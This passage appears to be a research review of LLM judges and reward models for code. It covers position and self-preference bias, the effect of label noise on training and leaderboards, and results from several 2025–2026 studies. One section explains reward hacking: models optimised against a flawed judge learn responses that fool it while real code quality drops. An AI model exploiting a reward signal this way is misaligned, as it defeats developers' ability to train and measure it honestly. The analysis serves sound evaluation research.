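On test generation, two runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agreed no more often than chance. On code generation, the note about tone raised agreement between runs from 59% to 86% because the model followed the note nearly every time, but average accuracy fell from 52.6% to 50.5%.

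Some replies contained no verdict. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave one 99% of the time, but Qwen3-4B gave one on only 49% of code generation pairs, 42% of repair pairs and 41% of test pairs. Often it kept writing until it reached its output limit, or it started solving the programming task instead of judging. If the judge was more likely to give no verdict on difficult pairs, leaving these cases out makes its accuracy and agreement look better than they are.

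### Do judges favour code from their own family?

A strong model that prefers its own code may be right to do so. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported self-preference on news summaries, where no test can settle which text is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers, including short Python problems. Eleven judges compared their own solutions with those of seven other models. On pairs with exactly one correct solution, the largest judges were usually right when they picked their own. But on the Python problems, when their own solution was the wrong one, large judges still picked it roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Across the tasks, judges made this mistake less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before choosing.

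That range reflects both favouritism and ordinary failures to spot a bug. Suppose a judge wrote response A and picks it over B 60% of the time. If it also picks another model's solution with the same fault over B 55% of the time, authorship explains only five percentage points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to the experiments from four earlier papers, including the Python problems. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or the reverse.

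Shared mistakes can produce the same pattern without favouritism. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), a model accepted many wrong test cases it had written, as one would expect if it misread the problem the same way twice.

Crupi and colleagues compared how eight older models judged their own code, other models' code and human code. Only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than the rest, and the effect was negligible. All eight models underrated human-written functions, which may be partly due to the study's design. The human functions were the benchmark's reference solutions, which should pass their tests, so a judge could err only by rejecting them. Model-written functions often failed, so judges had many chances to err by accepting them.

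Telling a judge which model wrote an answer has little effect by itself. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT that the first answer came from its own model family, its accuracy changed by less than a point on code generation and repair, and fell by three points on test generation. *Play Favorites* (2025), which was not specific to code, did find that GPT and Claude judges score models from their own families higher after accounting for quality. The evidence for a strong family bias in judging code is weak, but most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

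### Are recent judges steadier?

Mittal and colleagues' consistent and overall accuracies give a rough estimate of how often each judge changed its verdict when the order of the two candidates was swapped, or gave an unusable reply. For GPT-5, the rate was 14% on completions, 17% on chat pairs and 24% on edits. It ranged from 18% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4, 23% to 36% for GPT-4o, and 30% to 45% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are both thinking models, but GPT-5 had lower rates than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had higher ones.

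The most recent paper, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), repeats Jin and Chen's study with six models from November 2026, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Of the 3,341 requests that happened to run twice, 88 (2.6%) got a different verdict the second time, so these judges are nearly stable on the study's short programs.

The newer models were still biased toward rejecting code when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict. Of 2,537 verdicts on programs labelled correct, 158 changed from accept to reject under the longer prompt and only 22 changed the other way. Random variation would have moved about equal numbers in each direction. Under the original scoring, the longer prompt raised the share of correct programs rejected from 15% to 20% in Farrag's study, a much smaller rise than the one from 42% to 61% in Jin and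 Chen's study of older models. The effect was also smaller in stronger models, with a rise under a stricter set of labels of 7.8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Some of the judges' remaining apparent errors were due to wrong labels. Farrag looked for inputs that would break the rejected programs and found real defects in 79 that had passed an earlier check of the labels. With the labels corrected, the judges rejected 3.7% of correct programs with the short prompt and 5.9% with the long one. A gold label is worth rechecking when a current judge keeps disagreeing with it.

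This is good evidence that verdicts stay steady on short functions with written requirements. It doesn't show how current models respond to misleading comments or to notes about who wrote an answer.

### What the remedies remove

Judging each pair in both orders evens out a preference for one position and reveals the pairs whose verdict flips, which Chen and colleagues count as ties. But a judge that favors comments will pick the commented program in both orders, so its verdict will look consistent despite the bias.

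Repeated votes deal with instability, and only where the judge leans the right way. If it picks the better program 70% of the time on some pair, a majority of five votes is right 84% of the time. On a pair where it is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 16% of the time. How much voting can help depends on how many errors recur. When two runs disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is right, so a judge with accuracy a and repeat agreement r is wrong both times on this share of pairs:

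wrong twice = (1 − a) − (1 − r) / 2

For Zhao and colleagues' GPT judge on code repair, this gives 17.1% − 3.7% = 13.4%, so about 78% of its wrong verdicts would be wrong again on a second run. On test generation only 33% would be, so voting over repeated runs could correct more of them. The calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures cover the same pairs in the same order. Farrag's data resemble the repair case. A second run reversed only 28 of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct.

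A panel of different models can cancel the quirks of any one model, including any bias toward code from its own family, but it can't correct a mistake that all its members make. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three judges from two model families accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of a set of wrong programs. All three accepted the same 16%, more than double the 7% expected if their mistakes were independent. Requiring a unanimous vote also makes a panel reject more correct programs. Dividing one model into several agents does not create a panel. Aly and colleagues argue that a checker's evidence must be independent of the answer under review and must differ between the two candidates, and agents that all reread the same program can easily fail both requirements.

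Running the code gives a judge independent evidence if it runs the program under review. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while reviewing HumanEval programs. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It rejected 18% of the correct programs, compared with an average of 9% for the six models without tools.

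Reward models that score each response alone have no position bias, and the same model with the same settings gives the same code essentially the same score every time, but their verdicts can still be wrong. In Mittal and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4 scores about 65% on completions, 53% on edits and 62% on chat if each of its lost pairs gets half credit. The reward model GRM-Gemma-2B, which lost no pairs, scores 61%, 46% and 53%.

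Scoring responses separately doesn't remove surface bias either, since Moon and colleagues found it in judges that saw one program at a time. A reward model repeats such a bias exactly, so neither running it again nor swapping the order of the programs can reveal it. Changing a program's surface without changing its behaviour, then scoring it again, can. If deleting A's comments lowered its score by 0.8 points, those comments would raise its chance of beating an otherwise equally scored program from 50% to 69%.

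## What low agreement means for automated preference labels

The best judges match roughly 60% to 70% of developers' choices, and many do little better than guessing when a bug is subtle. If a developer uses such a judge to label training data, the trained model seems bound to suffer. The argument runs:

1. Judges often disagree with the gold label.
2. Training on a judge's labels copies the judge's mistakes into the model.
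3. So a model trained on those labels writes worse code.

Judges often disagree with the gold label, partly because the label is noisy. In the earlier voting example, a judge that agrees with 65% of single votes disagrees with the majority view on 25% of pairs, while single votes disagree with it on 20%, so the judge is closer to a single voter in accuracy than "65% accuracy" suggests. Whether a model trained on the judge's labels learns the judge's mistakes depends on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. Labels that are worse than good tests can still produce a better model than no training at all.

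### Random errors mostly cost data

Suppose a judge mislabels a random share e of pairs. If a label counts as +1 when it marks the better response as chosen and −1 when it doesn't, the average label is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. At e = 0.35, every 100 pairs have about 65 correct labels and 35 wrong ones, a net signal of 30.

The scatter around that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a model needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many noisy labels as clean ones to learn a pattern equally well. The formula is most accurate when each pair provides only a little information about the pattern.

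| Error rate e | Remaining signal, 1 − 2e | Labels needed, compared with error-free ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| 35% | 0.30 | 11 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |

At the error rates in the voting example, about 144 judge labels would be as informative as 100 programmers' votes. Using the judge would usually be worthwhile, because an automated label costs much less than a programmer's time.

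When label errors are random, a reward model can rank code more accurately than the labels it was trained on. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the k-th largest one, and 35% of the labels wrongly favour the version that ignores duplicates. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the reward model gives the correct version a 65% chance of winning, which is a lead of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points. At that gap, the effect of the correct labels in widening it balances the effect of the wrong labels in narrowing it. The lead is smaller than it would be with clean labels, but the reward model still ranks the correct version higher every time, although only 65% of the labels do. A large model trained on the same pairs for too long can lose this benefit by memorising individual wrong labels.

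### Errors that lean one way

Suppose the longer response is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one is better in the other 400. A judge biased toward length is right on 90% of the 600 and 40% of the 400, which makes 540 + 160 = 700 correct verdicts, or 70%. It picks the longer response 780 times, correctly in 540 pairs and wrongly in 240. A judge that is also 70% accurate but makes random errors picks the longer response 540 times, correctly in 420 pairs and wrongly in 120.

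The last column below is the lead that a reward model would give the longer response if length were all it could see.

| Labels | Accuracy | Longer response chosen | Lead for the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 100% | 600 | 0.41 |
| Random errors | 70% | 540 | 0.16 |
| Errors that favour length | 70% | 780 | 1.27 |

Random errors weaken the link between length and quality in the labels, while the biased judge triples it. More data doesn't correct this bias, because the judge would still pick the longer response in about 78,000 of 100,000 pairs. Most of its labels are wrong on pairs where the shorter response is better, so a model that fits them closely will learn to prefer the worse response in those pairs.

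For code, preferring longer answers can be worse than choosing at random. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that includes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to short Python problems. A naive rule that favors the more verbose answer was right on only 31% of those pairs, though it was close to 50% on mathematics and general knowledge.

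### What judge errors do to a leaderboard

Suppose a model truly beats a baseline on 70% of prompts, and the judge is right 65% of the time whichever side deserves to win. The judge credits the model with 65% of its wins and 35% of its losses:

0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.56

The model's 20-point lead over an even score shrinks to 6, again by the factor 1 − 2e. Random errors shrink every model's lead by the same proportion, so the expected order stays the same, but the gaps become harder to detect. With 600 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. Two models whose true win rates are 10 points apart would differ by only 3 on the leaderboard and could easily swap places. Dividing the leads by 0.3 to undo the shrinkage would also widen the margin of error to about 13 points.

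If the errors depend on which model wrote the code, the expected ranking can change as well. Suppose model X truly wins 45% of its comparisons, but the judge is biased toward its style and counts 80% of its wins and 50% of its losses as wins. X's measured win rate is then 63.5%. Model Y truly wins 55%, and the judge correctly labels 65% of its wins and 65% of its losses, so Y's measured win rate is 51.5%. The judge is about equally accurate on both models but wrongly ranks X above Y.

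Chat data from Frick and colleagues illustrate both cases. They had judges label 16,038 comparisons of 20 models that people had already voted on, leaving out ties, and compared the judges' rankings of the models with the human ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one prompt, agreed with 65.7% of the votes, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with people's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different prompt, agreed with 65.3% of the votes, but its correlation was 0.85. A judge that disagrees with a third of the votes can therefore rank models in nearly the same order as people do. Claude's lower correlation at similar accuracy suggests that its errors with that prompt favoured particular models.

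AutoCodeArena, the automated leaderboard from Zhuo and colleagues, depends on a judge of similar quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 62.2% of their users' votes when it had the programs' output. That test had three possible answers, including a tie, so the two-way formula doesn't apply directly. Calling a tie when the user picked a winner does less damage than picking the wrong winner, but the 62.2% figure counts both equally as disagreements.

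A simple example gives rough limits on how much these disagreements could distort win rates. Suppose a model beats the baseline on 70% of prompts and loses on the rest, with no true ties, and the judge disagrees with people's verdicts on a random 37.8% of prompts. If the judge picks the wrong winner whenever it disagrees, the measured win rate is 55%. If it calls a tie instead, and a tie counts as half a win, the measured rate is 62%. The gaps AutoCodeArena reports may therefore be much smaller than the real ones. The 62.2% agreement was measured against single, noisy votes on programs by older models, so the judge's accuracy on AutoCodeArena itself could be higher or lower.

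GPT-5 led that leaderboard by a wide margin, which is unlikely to come from random errors because they tend to narrow the gaps between models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tied for second place. The judge comes from the same family as these two models, so it may favor a style they share, even though the judge itself was excluded from the ranking. Small gaps in the middle of the table deserve little weight.

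### Training with errors added on purpose

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how wrong rewards affect a coding model. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 374 short Python problems, rewarding each attempt by the share of three unit tests it passed. Their training method, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. With probability p, they inverted all the test results for a group, so the worst attempts scored highest.

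Inverting the results reverses each attempt's position relative to the average. The expected training signal is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times the clean one, the same factor as for preference labels. Its direction stays correct as long as p is below one half.

With clean rewards, the model's average test score on 90 other problems rose from 48.7% before training to 89.0% late in training. With reward error rates of up to 20%, the score stayed within a point of 89.0%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25%, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

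The pattern of errors mattered even when the error rate was the same. With 10% of results inverted, the best score was 89.1% when the team inverted whole groups and 85.4% when it inverted test results independently. Group-level inversion keeps or reverses the order of all the attempts in a group, while independent errors scramble the order within it. Most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs per setting.

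Training tolerates this kind of noise better than it tolerates a real judge's errors. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a wrong reward in one round was usually right in the next, whereas a judge with a systematic bias repeats its mistakes. They also never added errors to the penalty for answers without a proper code block. The base model often failed to finish its answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the format.

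They then replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the coding model's score peaked at 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4% and fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores for the coding model kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of true passes, but the smaller one also marked more failures as passes. They did only one run per judge.

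Researchers disagree about how much noise training can tolerate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models noise as separate rates for accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones, and examines whether learning collapses beyond some threshold. According to Plesner and colleagues' summary, the analysis predicts that noise can mainly affect the speed of learning as long as the rewards remain informative. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues the opposite, in reply to earlier findings that Qwen models could learn mathematics from incorrect rewards. Its experiments recheck the supposedly wrong answers, because any correct ones among them would make training look more tolerant of noise than it is.

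### Training with code reward models

In experiments with real reward models, training on imperfect scores usually improved a model, though often by less than training on test results did. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 base models on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, using rewards either from the tests or from one of three reward models. The table gives the average share of solutions that passed on four coding benchmarks.

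| Source of the reward | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 29.3% | 35.1% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2% | 38.2% |
| Tests | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.6% | 43.4% |

Training with any of the three reward models improved on the untrained model's code, even though their labels were imperfect. Only Skywork and AceCodeRM led to worse code than training with tests did. Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over tests to its finer scores. When every attempt at a problem fails, tests give all of them the same reward and GRPO learns nothing, but a reward model can still rank them. The results have no error ranges, so CodeScaler's 1.5-point lead on the 8B model could be chance.

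CodeScaler's training labels came from tests, so it doesn't remove the need for them. Each of its preference pairs contains a solution that passed every test and another that failed at least one. On the kind of attempts it was trained on, it picks the correct solution in 87.9% of pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of the reward model on noisier labels. One version learned from problems with machine-written tests. A coding model trained with it solved 11.6% of Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0% for one trained with the original CodeScaler, and the gaps on two other benchmarks were smaller. For another version, they labeled a solution good if it passed more than 70% of its tests. The average across the four benchmarks fell only from 38.6% to 37.9%, and results on two of them, CodeContests and Codeforces, improved.

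*ACECODER* (2025), the paper that introduced AceCodeRM, generated tests automatically and used them to label pairs of programs without human annotators. It ran reinforcement learning separately with two rewards, the reward model's score and the share of tests passed. One run from a 7-billion-parameter base model improved results on HumanEval-plus by 25% and on MBPP-plus by 6% in 80 steps.

### Does pairwise accuracy predict usefulness?

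The most direct test is to train a separate model on each judge's preferences and have people compare the models. Frick and colleagues did this with nine reward models, each of which scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 mostly conversational prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and another became the rejected one. The team then used DPO to train one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's pairs, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models.

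Five of the nine copies scored 11 to 38 points above the original model on the site's scale. The other four scored 2 to 6 points below it, well within the margin of error. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy at ranking the 20 existing models had almost no predictive value, so a judge that is good at ranking models may not be good at labelling pairs. Among these strong reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results.

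The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. It was also the highest correlation among many metrics, so it is probably an overestimate. The experiment mostly concerned chat. InternLM2-7B, the reward model behind the third-best copy, was right on only 44% of the Python pairs.

Paul and colleagues tested whether reward models can find correct code in a long list of solutions. They collected 40 solutions per problem from several language models, ran them against tests, and had each reward model rank them. They used Hits@10 to measure how well each reward model retrieved completely correct solutions. Hits@10 is usually defined as the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the ten ranked highest.

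Athene-RM-70B has 81.2% accuracy on the pairwise benchmark and CodeScaler-8B has 79.1%, but on the C++ lists Athene's Hits@10 is 25% and CodeScaler's is 95%. Hits@10 usually means the share of lists with at least one correct solution in the top ten. By that definition, randomly ranking the 40 solutions in each list would score 25% if only one were correct and 78% if five were, so Athene's ranking is at best no better than random. The problems come from programming contests, which suits CodeScaler.

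The size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, because Hits@10 doesn't always agree with the test's other measure, the correlation between a reward model's ranking and the true one. A Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters has a Hits@10 of 80% and a correlation of 0.10, while Athene-RM-8B has a Hits@10 of 34% and a correlation of 0.35.

Zhu and colleagues also used five of these reward models in their training experiments, so the models' benchmark scores can be compared with the code the models helped produce. The edited-pairs column gives accuracy on C++ pairs with changes designed to fool a judge.

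| Reward model | Correctness pairs | Hits@10, C++ | Edited pairs, C++ | 8B coding model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 94.7% | 73.3% | 38.6% |
| CodeScaler-4B | 85.6% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 37.2% |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 80.9% | 90.9% | 63.1% | 35.4% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 34.2% | 62.2% | 33.2% |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 87.3% | 91.5% | 56.8% | 29.3% |

CodeScaler-8B and the Skywork model are almost equally accurate on correctness pairs, but the coding models trained with them differ by 9 points. Hits@10 doesn't match the training results either, since Skywork scores far higher than AceCodeRM on it but produces a worse coding model. Only scores on the edited pairs rank all five reward models in the same order as the training results. Five models, three of them from one series, are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a reward model that often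 misjudges edited code would work poorly in training.

A reward model can also have high pairwise accuracy when its scores barely differ. If it scores every correct program 0.01 points above every wrong one, its accuracy is perfect, but the model being trained gets little signal to learn from. Venkatkrishna and colleagues cite a proof that even a perfectly accurate verifier can stall learning in this way. They also warn against treating training results as a clean measure of a verifier, because the results also depend on the base model's existing abilities and the training method. For example, some models improve even when the rewards are random.

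### Why optimising harder brings out a judge's errors

A benchmark measures a judge's errors at the rate they naturally occur, while optimising against the judge favours responses that trigger them. Suppose half of a model's responses are wrong, and 1% of all responses are wrong but contain a feature that makes the judge score them above everything else. Then 2% of wrong responses have this feature, so it lowers the judge's accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong response by at most 2 points.

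In best-of-N, the judge picks such a response whenever one is available:

| Number of responses, N | Chance that the judge picks a fooling response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% |

Reinforcement learning also changes the model that writes the responses. Each time a response fools the judge and earns a high reward, the model becomes more likely to write others like it. The judge's average score for the code rises while the code gets worse, as happened with the 4-billion-parameter judge. That experiment doesn't show what the coding model exploited, and it compares the judge's scores on training problems with test results on other problems.

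Frick and colleagues saw the same effect in best-of-N on short Python problems, where picking from more responses eventually gave worse code with many of the reward models. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the trained model's rating better than the reward model's average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

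When Zhu and colleagues extended training to 44,000 problems, the run with the Skywork reward model collapsed, with responses growing longer and their scores dropping. The run with AceCodeRM got steadily worse, while CodeScaler's run stayed stable and reached 39.6%. Part of the difference comes from simple safeguards. Zhu and colleagues accept only a single block of code that parses and give anything else the lowest reward, so the model can't earn a high reward for broken code that looks plausible. On the original 24,000 problems, adding these safeguards to the Skywork reward model raised the average result from 29.3% to 32.0%.

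The risk therefore depends on how the developer uses the labels. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a model less opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses than reinforcement learning does, because the judge never scores the model's new responses. A judge that is good enough to label a dataset once may still be unsafe as the source of reward for thousands of training steps.

### Using tests and dropping unstable verdicts

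Good tests remain the best source of correctness labels, but weak tests aren't always better than a reward model. On synthetic problems with machine-written tests, Zhu and colleagues got 33.5% with the tests as the reward and 35.3% with the reward model CodeScaler. It makes sense to train a reward model on problems with reliable tests, then use it on problems without them.

When only a judge is available, developers can show it each pair in both orders and drop the pairs on which its verdict flips. For the earlier example of a judge that flips on 20% of pairs, this raises label accuracy from 65% to 68.75%. If the remaining errors are random, the useful information in the labels is proportional to the number of pairs times (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. For every 100 original pairs, dropping the flipped ones raises this value from 100 × 0.30² = 9.0 to 80 × 0.375² = 11.25.

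That is a 25% gain for twice as many calls to the judge. If new pairs are easy to generate, using the extra calls to judge another 100 pairs in a single order would give 18.0 instead. Dropping pairs whose verdict flips is worthwhile mainly when pairs are scarce, and it doesn't remove a bias that persists when the order is swapped.

### What abstention does to the remaining data

A judge can also abstain when it has no basis for a verdict. Aly and colleagues added a rule that makes their multi-agent judge abstain when its questions about the two programs are identical. The rule needs no gold labels and improved accuracy by 14 to 15 points at each level of difficulty.

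The rule kept 62.5% of easy comparisons, 54.3% of medium ones and 37.9% of hard ones. A dataset that began with equal numbers of each would end up 40% easy, 35% medium and 25% hard. A reward model trained on it would see fewer hard comparisons than easy ones, although hard comparisons are where it most needs to improve.

Dropping pairs can also preserve a bias while removing every error. The earlier judge that favors longer responses gave 540 correct verdicts for the longer response and 160 for the shorter one. If it could abstain on exactly the 300 pairs it gets wrong, the remaining 700 labels would all be correct, but 77% of them would favor the longer response. That is almost the same as the 78% before and well above the 60% of all pairs in which the longer response is actually better. The reward model could still learn to use length as a shortcut. Developers should therefore compare the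 dropped pairs with the kept ones on features such as length, difficulty and programming language.

### Checking a sample by hand

A random sample with human labels can show both how often the judge errs and in which direction. Suppose programmers label 200 of the 1,000 pairs. They would estimate the judge's overall accuracy at about 70%, give or take 6 points. Splitting the sample by which response the programmers preferred would show about 90% accuracy in one group and 40% in the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues estimated that having three developers label a pair costs $6.10, so the sample would cost about $1,200.

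How much the sample can improve a leaderboard depends on the judge's accuracy. The simplest correction takes the win rate from the judge's verdicts on the other prompts and adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts on the sample. Suppose the true win rate is 70%, people label 200 prompts, and a judge with 65% accuracy labels 600 others. The corrected win rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, compared with about 6 for the human labels alone, so using the judge makes the estimate worse. Weighting the judge's verdicts optimally avoids that, but even with unlimited verdicts, it would reduce the variance to only about 8% below that of the human labels alone. For a judge with 90% accuracy, the reduction would be about 60%.

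Developers can use the sample to convert the judge's verdicts into probabilities, then train a reward model on those instead of on firm labels. The judge biased towards length is right in 540 of the 780 pairs where it picks the longer response (69%), and in 160 of the 220 where it picks the shorter one (73%). Summed over all 1,000 pairs, the probabilities favour the longer response 540 + 60 = 600 times, which is the true number.

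The correction doesn't make individual labels more accurate, so the model still needs more data than it would with clean labels. With 200 checked pairs, the two probabilities also have margins of error of about 7 and 13 percentage points. The correction restores the balance only for the feature used to split the sample. For example, splitting by length would not correct a preference for comments where comments and length aren't correlated.
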